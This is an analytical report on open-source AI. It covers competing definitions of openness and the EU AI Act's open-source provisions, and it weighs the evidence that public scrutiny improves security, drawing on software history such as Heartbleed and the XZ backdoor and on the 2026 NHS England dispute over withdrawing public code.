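# Open-source AI as a security and quality strategy: arguments and evidence

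## What counts as open-source AI

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence that its makers release with the rights and materials other people need to use, study, change and share it. The idea comes from software such as Linux, the operating system behind most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Anyone may read and change Linux's source code, and its supporters have long argued that this makes it more secure as well as cheaper. Advocates now make a similar case for AI. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* is typical in arguing that open models help researchers study safety, lower the barriers for small firms and public bodies, and are catching up with proprietary systems. Critics answer that nobody can recall a model after its release, that some people will use it to do harm, and that a model's numerical weights are much harder to inspect than source code.

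People on both sides use "open" to mean quite different things. The arguments that apply to a given model depend on what its developer has published.

### What a language model consists of

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. To make one, a developer designs the calculation, gathers a very large body of text, and runs a training program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the predictions are good. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer can decide separately whether to publish the design, the training text, the training program, and the weights.

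| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the calculation: its layers and how they connect | Understand the structure; train a new model of the same design |
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds | With the architecture and code to run it, use the model on their own computers, test it without asking anyone, and train it further |
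| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces answers | Run the model as the developer does and repeat the published tests |
| Training code | The programs and settings that prepare the data and adjust the weights | See how the developer trained the model; repeat the process on other data |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Trace a flaw to its origin; look for bias or private material; attempt to rebuild the model |
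| Documentation | Reports on the model's purpose, data, test results and known limits | Compare the developer's claims with their own findings |

For most users the weights matter most. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who fine-tunes a general model, training it a little more on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his manner. Fine-tuning doesn't require the original training data. But training discards much of what that data contained, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the text from the weights. If a model overuses the word "delve", Nobel and colleagues note, the cause may be formal Nigerian English in the training set, but outsiders who lack the data can only guess.

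Even with the full training data, most people could not retrain a large model as its developer can, because few have the high-performance computers required. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker (2026) counts this barrier among the main differences between AI and ordinary software.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually gives customers access to the model over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold other components. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most advanced models because many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or the full code.

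Open-source AI requires more, but how much more is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, published version 1.0 of a definition in October 2024. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) reports that the work took two years. Under the definition, a developer has to supply the parameters (the weights and other learned settings), the code, and "data information", a detailed account of the training data. *The Open Source AI Definition* also requires anyone who advertises "open source weights" to include the data information and the code used to produce them.

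In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding scale with four labels. "Weights Available AI" comes with its weights and the code to run it, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" comes with the same materials under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" also includes the training code and as much of the training data as the developer can share, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes all of the training data.

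Few prominent models get past the middle of that scale. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, applied the labels to 68 of them. Twenty-eight were closed, 20 were weights-available, 20 were open-weight, and none met either open-source standard. RedMonk left out two well-known models that come with data and code because they were not competitive with the rest, so the result applies only to leading models. Still, when a minister or a company praises open-source AI, they are most likely talking about an open-weight model.

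### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative starts from an old software rule that a program's author must supply it in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, which is the source code. According to the initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who examined existing AI systems concluded that for a model, the code for training and data processing matters more than the data. People who modify a model normally start from the finished weights and train further.

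The definition therefore sets different requirements for data depending on what the law allows. Developers must share data that is free to copy and pass on. For data that is public or that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee, they need only say where to get it. If they cannot share the data, as with patient records, they must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could assemble an equivalent set from its own patients. The Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine. Copyright is another reason not to require developers to share all their data, at least in Europe. All Things Open notes that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them.

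This is a good argument about what developers can lawfully do, but a weaker one about scrutiny, because outsiders cannot check a description of data without the data itself. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the definition but called its data requirements contentious.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open technology that serves the UN's development goals, took the stricter position. Its standard requires developers to publish all the data used to train, validate and test a system, under open licences, along with the code, architecture and weights (Mirón Torres, 2025, *AI systems as digital public goods*). Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), who work for the Alliance, concede in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that fewer systems qualify as a result and that some useful ones trained on sensitive data will fail.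 The Alliance is now reviewing the data requirement. A report for the Asian Development Bank has urged it to accept controlled access to sensitive data instead, but so far the Alliance has declined to relax the requirement before the review is finished.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which the Linux Foundation promotes, distinguishes two things the word "open" can refer to: how many of a model's parts the developer has released, and under what licences. It lists 17 components in three classes. Class III covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training and testing, and Class I adds the datasets, the code used to prepare them and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training. Every required component needs an open licence except the datasets, which qualify under any licence or none. A Class I model may therefore include datasets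 that outsiders can read but not reuse. Such a model would fail the Alliance's standard, even though Gimpel and Mirón Torres describe their threshold as the Framework's top class.

The G7 text falls in between. It allows a developer to withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the text, describes this exception as narrower than its own. Baker advises the EU to act before one definition prevails. She would make the Initiative's definition the minimum for public funding and give more money and computing time to projects that satisfy the stricter schemes. That seems sensible for a funder, which can pay more for greater openness. A label is less helpful to a body that has to judge whether a particular model is safe, because that body needs to know which parts it can examine.

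### What the EU's AI Act says

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has its own test for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53(2) applies to models released under a "free and open-source licence", which lets people obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. These conditions do not require the provider to release the training data or training code, so many open-weight models that fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition can count as open source in EU law.

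A provider that qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), a qualifying provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on these rules that these duties remain because a free licence does not in itself reveal much about the data or how the developer respected copyright.

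Those guidelines are strict about licences in most respects. A licence disqualifies a model if it bans commercial use, bans redistribution or requires large companies to seek extra permission. Charging for access also disqualifies a model, though a provider may sell optional support. The Commission is more lenient than open-source tradition in accepting proportionate, safety-oriented terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a court could still reject this lenient reading.

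None of these exemptions covers models with systemic risk, roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider may contest the classification. If it stands, the provider must supply the full documentation, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse a provider when its model poses systemic risk.

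A separate provision, Article 2(12), exempts AI systems (the finished applications that people use) from the Act if they are released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, engage in a prohibited practice (Article 5) or fall under the transparency rules (Article 50). A public-facing chatbot will usually fall under Article 50, which requires that users know they are dealing with a machine, so publishing the chatbot's code does not by itself exempt a public authority from the Act. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a fourth open-source provision, Article 25(4), which concerns suppliers of components for high-risk systems.

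The EU amended the Act through a package that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The package left the open-source rules for models unchanged. The Commission's updated text marks amended passages, and none are in Article 53. Article 2(12), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), matches the wording that Linux Foundation Europe quoted before the reform. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

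### Testing the definitions

The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral under a permissive licence but did not release the training data. Anyone may download, run and fine-tune the model and sell the result. Outsiders can test its behaviour but cannot inspect the data it learned from. Mixtral did not pass when the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tried out their definition on existing models, and it would also fail the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard. Its G7 label would be "Open Weights AI". Under the AI Act, such a model can claim the open-source exemptions if its provider publishes the required information and it poses no systemic risk.

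Nobel and colleagues point to two restrictions in the licence for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model, and the licence prohibited a list of uses. Either restriction disqualifies the model as open source in the traditional sense, and the Commission's guidelines list user thresholds of this kind as disqualifying under the Act. The licence restricts what people may lawfully do with the model, but it does little to limit inspection by most outsiders. A security researcher could still download the weights and probe them much as with Mixtral.

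BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, is harder to classify. The Open Source Initiative thinks it would probably meet its definition if its legal terms changed, so the obstacle is the licence rather than missing components. *The Model Openness Framework* classes BLOOM as "source-available" because the licence restricts some uses. The same licence might still satisfy EU law if the Commission judged those restrictions to be proportionate safety terms.

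OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, are fully documented models that come with data, code and weights. Both passed the Initiative's trial. Apertus, a Swiss public model, is also fully documented. Researchers who find something odd in such a model's answers can search the training data for the cause and, given enough computing power, retrain the model without the suspect material. The Alliance would still have to examine the licence on each dataset before recognising such a model as a digital public good.

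A ministry might buy the right to run a proprietary model on its own servers and publish the source code of the chat program its staff use to reach the model. Officials may well describe the whole system as open-source and sovereign, which is partly true. The ministry decides where its employees' questions and documents go, who can read the logs, and when to install a new version. Outsiders can look for security holes in the chat program and submit corrections, and another administration can reuse it.

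The model itself remains closed to the public. Outsiders cannot download the weights, test them without permission from the ministry or the supplier, or publish a repaired version. The ministry's own engineers may be able to run tests if the contract allows it, which is useful but does not amount to public scrutiny. The open chat program also does not qualify the supplier for the exemption under Article 53, because that depends on the model's licence. Baker similarly argues that hosting an openly licensed Chinese model on European servers does not reveal how the developer trained it or give the host the ability to audit and reproduce it. The host of a proprietary model faces the same limits and also lacks the right to share the weights with anyone who might help.

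A company can also do the reverse and send its questions to an open-weight model on a commercial cloud. The public can then examine the model, but the company has no control over the hosting. There are therefore three separate questions to ask about any public service: whether anyone can download the model, whether anyone can read the code around it, and who runs the computers. The answers can differ within one project, and they matter for France's Assistant IA and the EU Institutional LLM, two systems for public administrations.

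### Three promises and their evidence

Advocates promise security, quality and accessibility, often in one breath. A model could deliver any one of them without the others.

Security here means the resistance of a system and its data to attack. Good evidence that openness improves security would be a record of outsiders finding weaknesses the developer had missed, someone repairing them, and the repairs reaching the people who run the model. A long list of discovered flaws is weak evidence if the flawed copies stay in use. The comparison should be with closed models, whose developers also hire testers and can correct every user's copy at once. Misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, needs separate assessment because a model that is well defended against attackers can still help criminals. The measure for misuse is marginal risk, which is what the release adds to what people could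 already do with existing models and other tools.

The basic evidence for quality is a comparison of open and closed models on the same tasks at the same date, ideally the tasks and languages of the people who will use them. A good score does not show that openness produced it, since a rich company can train an excellent model alone and then release it. That would require evidence that outsiders measurably improved a released model.

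Accessibility covers both who can run a model and who does. It depends on the price of the hardware, the skills an organisation needs, the languages the model handles and the terms of the licence. Download counts are weak evidence of accessibility because many downloaded models are never used. Baker suggests that European projects should measure voluntary adoption and user satisfaction, which are harder to track but much more informative.

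## The public-scrutiny argument and its record in software

The idea that openness improves security is older than computers. Cryptographers held a version of it in the nineteenth century, programmers made a stronger claim in the 1990s, and researchers have since compared that claim with what happened to real software. The full argument has four premises:

1. Release gives outsiders what they need to find flaws in a system.
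2. Competent outsiders do look for them.
3. Someone repairs the flaws they find, and the repairs reach the people who run the system.
4. Defenders gain more from all this than attackers do.

Releasing a system makes it more secure if all four conditions hold, but can do harm if any one fails. If nobody friendly examines the code, its only readers are people hoping to break in. If users don't install a fix, attackers can learn from its announcement which flaw to exploit.

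### From Kerckhoffs to Linus's law

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a good military cipher. The most famous is that the system "must not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it (translated in Hall, Mundahl and Park, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, 2025). Only the key has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can choose another the same day, but replacing a whole cipher system takes much longer. The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced the principle to "The enemy knows the system being used".

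Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should build a system that stays secure even if its design becomes public. The principle doesn't require them to publish the design or guarantee that anyone would study it if they did. It also doesn't imply that hiding a design is useless. Hall and colleagues concede that attackers may take longer to break a well-built system if they must first work out how it operates. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives designers false confidence and, in security researchers' long experience, tends to produce weaker systems. British government policy follows the same reasoning. The guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, published days after NHS England made its code private, assumes that public bodies do not rely on hidden source code as a primary defence.

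The stronger claim comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who described the making of Linux in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote, and he called this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He also put the claim more carefully, arguing that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious.

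That version is about how fast a crowd can diagnose a problem, provided that the crowd exists. It doesn't address attackers. It also covers people who only run a program and report what goes wrong, so a company with closed code and many testers could benefit too. Microsoft, which had an obvious interest as a competitor of Linux, made this point in *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*.

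Raymond's law fits ordinary bugs better than security flaws. A bug that crashes a word processor annoys thousands of people, and some of them complain. A security flaw may cause no trouble for years, until somebody exploits it, so finding it usually takes someone with the right skills who is looking for it. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this problem in 1999. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier (2020) recalled that he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated, while many good engineers had studied the security code in Linux.

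### Anderson's result

Even if many people inspect open source code for flaws, attackers can inspect it too. In 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under some standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

He starts from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how a program improves as people test it. A large program has many bugs, and each shows up at its own average rate. Testers soon find a bug that appears every ten minutes but take far longer to find one that appears once a year. As testing goes on, the bugs that remain are rarer ones, and progress slows.

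Let ε be the rate at which a particular bug shows up, in failures per hour of testing. The chance that testers have still missed it after t hours is e^(−εt). If ρ(ε) describes how many bugs the program started with at each rate, the failure rate that remains after t hours is

E(t) = ∫ ε ρ(ε) e^(−εt) dε

In Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the appendix contains an argument that for large programs ρ(ε) is close to K/ε over the range that matters. This means that there are about as many bugs in each tenfold band of rarity: as many that appear every 100 to 1,000 hours, say, as every 1,000 to 10,000. The ε in the integral then cancels, which leaves

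E(t) ≈ K/t

Here K is a constant that reflects the quality of the original code. To halve the failure rate, testers have to double their total testing time.

Now suppose that access to the source code makes flaws λ times easier to find. In t hours, testers with the code do the work of λt hours without it and bring the failure rate down to K/(λt). But attackers have the code too and search λ times faster, so they come across flaws at a rate of λ × K/(λt) = K/t. That is the rate they would have faced if the code had stayed closed. (Anderson sets it up the other way round, with closure making flaws λ times harder to find, but the algebra is the same.)

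A numerical example shows how much depends on who has the code and when. It uses K = 10, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5, the top of the 3-to-5 range that Anderson cites for mature systems.

| Who can read the source code | Failure rate for someone searching without it | Time an attacker needs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither testers nor attackers | 10/10,000, or 1 per 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
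| Both | 10/50,000, or 1 per 5,000 hours | 5,000 ÷ 5 = 1,000 hours |
| Attackers only, because the owner published after closed testing | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 hours |
| Testers only | 1 per 5,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

An owner who suddenly publishes the code of an old closed program is in the third row until friendly readers catch up. A company would like to be in the fourth, where its own staff can read the code and nobody else can. Anderson doubts that it can stay there. A few dozen employees may test a product for months, but tens of thousands of outside users then test it without the code, and their combined testing soon far exceeds what the employees did, even if λ is as high as 100. This argument is less convincing for a company that keeps testing intensively after release and finds most of the flaws itself.

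Anderson's result assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. He did not conclude from it that openness is irrelevant. He compared the result to a theorem in economics under which, in ideal conditions, every well-behaved auction design earns the seller the same amount. Real auctions of mobile-phone spectrum earned large sums for some governments and very little for others. The theorem was still useful because it helped economists identify the conditions that made the difference.

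### What tips the balance

Some departures from Anderson's ideal favour open systems. Their code may start out better, which means a lower K. Programmers take more care when strangers will read their work, and in Anderson's view open projects attract unusually able volunteers, many of them graduate students. Users of open software may also report problems more usefully. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If users were all equally good testers, Windows should have been far more reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or better testing. This is suggestive at best, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people search.

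Publicity also puts pressure on suppliers. Anderson's team repeatedly saw companies keep quiet about flaws until television coverage or something similar forced them to act. The team gave one supplier nine months' notice before publishing, and the supplier spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame. Without outside attention, flaws can also remain undiscovered. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took any interest in the special processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value as a protection.

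Other departures favour closed systems, at least for a time. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source to see whether it applies, while checking Windows takes much more work. Source code also shows attackers which parts are new, and new code contains the most bugs. Neither would help attackers much if users installed patches immediately, but users often wait, sometimes for the good reason that an update might break a critical system. Anderson observed that most network attacks exploited flaws that already had patches.

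Attention is also uneven. Anderson points out that attackers can all concentrate on one target while defenders have to protect every target. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them and are unlikely to examine an obscure device driver as closely as a hostile government would. Each user also has a reason to leave the checking to others, since everyone benefits from it. Anderson cites work by the economist Hal Varian showing that when security depends on the sum of everybody's efforts, people always contribute too little, although more participants still help.

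Attackers have a further advantage whether the code is open or closed, because they need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours. An attacker should find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding that bug first. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, concluded that publishing and fixing flaws might do more harm than good, because a patched program is hardly any safer and an unpatched one becomes trivial to attack. His argument depends on different people rarely finding the same flaw. Andy Ozment studied the operating system OpenBSD and found that people found the same flaws more often than chance would suggest, and he favoured disclosure.

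### Comparisons of open and closed software

Which of these effects is stronger is an empirical question, and good comparisons are scarce. The most direct, *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011), covers 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed. Schryen collected their published vulnerabilities from the US government's national database in January 2009, then searched by hand for evidence that the suppliers had fixed them. Open and closed packages can be compared directly in four types of program.

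| Type of program | Closed package | Open package |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7: 74 flaws, 66% unpatched | Firefox 2: 167 flaws, 20% unpatched |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 23 flaws, 65% unpatched | Thunderbird 1: 110 flaws, 5% unpatched |
| Web server | IIS 5: 83 flaws, 48% unpatched | Apache 2: 80 flaws, 26% unpatched |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 99 flaws, 4% unpatched | OpenOffice 2: 19 flaws, 21% unpatched |

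In the median open package, 17.6 per cent of published flaws had no patch, against 30.4 per cent in the median closed one. Closed suppliers varied enormously, however. Apple had left only 7 per cent of the flaws in Mac OS X unpatched, half the share in the open system Debian. Six of the nine closed packages came from Microsoft, so the closed median largely reflects that company's practice of repairing serious flaws and leaving many minor ones. Schryen concluded that a supplier's policy matters more than whether its code is open, though he noted that none of the open packages had an extremely bad record.

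The flaws in open software were also somewhat less severe, with a median score of 5.7 out of 10 against 6.8. With so few packages, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine if there were no real difference. In Schryen's study, any general advantage of open or closed software was too small to detect among 17 packages, though the differences between suppliers were easy to see. This does not show that open and closed software are equally secure. The study also covers only published flaws, so a supplier that quietly fixes a hole looks better than one that announces it.

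In 12 of Schryen's 17 packages, people kept reporting new flaws at a steady rate for as long as he had data. If public scrutiny were making all bugs shallow, that rate ought to fall as fewer flaws remained. Other studies have found that flaws often survive for years. Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that flaws present in OpenBSD from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, even though the project is known for its attention to security. Schneier cites research by the code-hosting company GitHub in which vulnerabilities in open-source libraries went unnoticed for four years on average. Qu (2026), writing on a company blog, analysed 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that they stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. These figures rule out the simplest reading of Linus's law, but they don't show that closed software does better, because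 outsiders can rarely date the origin of a flaw in code they cannot see.

### Whether more people means fewer flaws

Another test is whether the parts of an open project that more people work on are safer. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, examined this in the Linux kernel used by Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, asking whether Linus's law holds without limit or whether a project can have too many developers. Meneely's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. He used each project's records to count the developers who had changed each file before a release, then checked which files later needed a security fix.

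In all three projects, vulnerable files had been changed by more developers than other files had. In the kernel, the average was 5.0 developers for vulnerable files and 2.2 for the rest. Of the kernel files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4 per cent were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 per cent of the others. Files changed by separate groups of developers who did not otherwise work together were also more likely to contain flaws. But files changed by nine or more developers made up only 9.5 per cent of the vulnerable kernel files, so having many developers change the same file explains at most a small part of the problem.

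Meneely found that files changed by more developers had more known vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence against Linus's law than he suggests. He counted only people who changed a file, whereas Raymond's claim also covers those who read or test it. Important and complicated files attract more developers, and they probably contain more flaws for the same reason. Above all, Meneely could count only known vulnerabilities, and if more eyes find more flaws, files with more developers should have more known vulnerabilities, as he found.

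A later study measured more directly how many people examined the code. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Code with more reviewers again tended to have more vulnerabilities, but code reviewed by people with security experience tended to have fewer. This too is a correlation within one project, but it fits Schneier's view that what matters is whether competent people examine the code, and it suggests that adding reviewers without that competence does little good.

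### Heartbleed and XZ

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In 2012 its maintainers released a version with a mistake in a minor feature that lets two computers check that they are still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the actual message. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive about that much data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption keys.

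The mistake, which became known as Heartbleed, stayed in the publicly available code for two years. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently. The error was simple and OpenSSL was about as important as any software on the internet, yet very few people were checking the code. The project depended on a handful of developers and very little money. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," said Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. His organisation responded with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which companies paid for work on essential open-source projects.

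Heartbleed refutes only part of the argument, the assumption that important code attracts enough competent readers without anyone arranging it. Outsiders did find the flaw, and the maintainers released a fix on the day it became public. Zemlin's remedy was to pay people to review the code, as suppliers of closed software also have to do.

The XZ attack of 2024 exploited a project's openness to outside contributors. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and one tired volunteer had maintained it for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years submitting useful work, gained the volunteer's trust, and received authority to publish new releases. Jia Tan then added a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on affected machines over the internet. Part of the backdoor was disguised as test data, and another part was only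 in the packaged files that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository where a reviewer would normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ backdoor while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached trial versions of Debian and Fedora but not the stable versions that most servers run. Openness had allowed a stranger with no verified identity to take over part of a critical project. It also allowed Freund, who had no connection with XZ, to trace the delay to the responsible code and publish what he found, after which distributors withdrew the affected versions. But he was lucky, and he was not reviewing the code when he noticed the problem.

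The XZ case also shows that the argument depends on two easily overlooked conditions. Outside contributors must be honest, or others must be able to catch the dishonest ones. The program people run must also match the code the public can read. Closed software has a similar problem. In 2020 attackers planted a backdoor in updates from the American company SolarWinds, whose customers had no source code to check them against.

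### European advocates and AI

The argument reached European AI policy without much of this history. Theben, Gunderson and colleagues (2021) wrote *Challenges and limits of an open source approach to Artificial Intelligence* for the European Parliament's special committee on AI. They say that the open-source community adds a layer of security by continually monitoring code for flaws, which is especially useful while a technology is new. They also expect open code to make AI systems easier to audit and bias easier to detect, provided someone makes complex algorithms readable for citizens.

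Their only source for the claim about monitoring is a trade-press article, and elsewhere in the study they give reasons to doubt the claim. They note that most open-source software has no dedicated support team, so security patches may never arrive, and that volunteers can leave a project at any time. They also cite a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source framework for web applications, that let intruders view, change and delete data at businesses and government bodies. The study predates the public release of ChatGPT, and its leading examples of open-source AI include TensorFlow, a library of code for building models. The record of open software applies directly to such a library, which a programmer can read and correct line by line, but less directly to a model's weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has compared open models to Linux. In response, Nobel and colleagues accepted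 that anyone can probe such a model for weaknesses but thought the comparison weaker when the training data is missing.

In Britain, the Social Market Foundation, a cross-party think tank, made the case in *Keeping the door open* (Robinson, 2025), which covers AI in public services. According to Quinn's summary, *Open Source AI Vital to Public Sector Tech Adoption, Says Think Tank*, the Foundation expects better security for two reasons. Public bodies could run open models in government data centres, so that health and financial records never leave a trusted environment. And because more people can examine the models, they can find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. The Foundation adds that openness would help officials understand a model's biases and avoid lock-in.

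The first of these reasons concerns who runs the computers, so it applies equally to a closed model on a department's own servers. Only the second relies on public scrutiny, and it needs the same competent attention that OpenSSL lacked. The Foundation acknowledges that the public sector struggles to recruit and keep people with the necessary technical skills, that funding favours one-off projects over continuing maintenance, and that public bodies coordinate poorly. Each of these problems makes people in government less likely to find or repair a flaw in an open model.

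Baker argues from her experience leading Mozilla for more than 25 years. In her view, the belief that "secret is safer" returns with every new technology, but secrecy mainly protects the company. It lets a supplier hide mistakes, makes regulation harder and leaves customers to trust a brand. When people asked whether Mozilla's open methods made its Firefox browser less secure, she writes, Mozilla responded with a public process for handling bugs, volunteers around the world and a programme that paid people who found flaws. She adds that the internal security practices she saw at some of the largest software companies of the time put convenience and profit well ahead of customers' safety.

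Baker has a stake in the argument, and nobody outside those companies can check what she saw. Schryen's figures give her some support. Firefox 2 had more than twice as many published flaws as Internet Explorer 7, yet Mozilla had left 34 unpatched while Microsoft had left 49. But Mozilla was a well-organised body with paid staff, and the figures don't show how much of the difference came from its openness and how much from its resources.

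She therefore advises the EU to treat openness as "a security method", but she does not expect publication alone to be enough. She recommends public money to test and strengthen open-source projects before release, and legal protection for people who report vulnerabilities.

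## AI bug-finding and the dispute over British public-sector code

Most of the evidence on open software dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took skilled people a lot of work. AI models have greatly reduced that work. In tests on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus found 22 security flaws, and the company's later Claude Mythos Preview helped to identify 271, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The severity of the 271 is unknown, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the increase is large. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from June 2026, describes a month in which nine public bodies used advanced models to search published government code. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time.

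If attackers can use AI to find bugs as easily as defenders can, publishing code may have become a mistake. In May 2026, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, began making its code private because of this concern. Days later, the government's digital standards body advised departments to keep their code public.

The dispute is about source code, not model weights. It matters for the programs around an AI model, such as a chat interface or log-in page, but it cannot settle whether releasing a model makes the model safer.

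### NHS England withdraws its code

In early May 2026, reports emerged of an internal NHS England note, SDLC-8, telling teams to make their public code repositories private unless they obtained an explicit exception. Näder (2026) writes in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that NHS England presented this as a temporary measure to stop automated systems from scanning its code for vulnerabilities.

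*Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) traces the decision to flaws that NHS England learned of through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Willison, 2026) gives the same explanation.

The note contradicted NHS England's Service Standard, which requires new code to be open and reusable. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for open public software, objected immediately. It argued in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that withdrawing code leaves existing copies in circulation and does not stop attackers from examining the running services, while it shuts out people who might have reported problems. More than 2,000 people signed an open letter within days.

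On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets technical standards for British departments, and its parent ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance tells departments to keep code open by default. It also warns them against copying organisations that had restricted their repositories because of AI, though it does not name NHS England.

NHS England did not change course. Kimmich and John report that estimates in mid-May of the number of closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. Näder counted at least 152 more repositories, across four NHS-related organisations, that had disappeared from their public addresses between the beginning of September and 23 November. About a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. The missing material included code for primary care, vaccination and screening,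 and the analysis behind some health statistics.

Näder works for the FSFE, and his figure of 152 comes from a volunteer's list, which shows that a repository has left its old address but not why. The volunteer has also kept copies of repositories from many government bodies. In *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)*, List (2026) looked through this archive and found mostly website code, statistical scripts and a few pieces of server software. She was more worried about what officials might delete in future than about anything already gone.

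The Service had little power to insist. Kimmich and John, arguing on behalf of the advocacy body OpenUK, point out that NHS England has considerable operational independence and that government-wide digital standards are enforced inconsistently.

### The argument for keeping code open

The Service first argues that publishing code does not create the weaknesses in it. A faulty log-in check lets the wrong people in whether or not strangers can read its code. Attackers can often find such a fault from outside, by probing the running program or by fuzzing it (feeding it large amounts of odd input to see what breaks).

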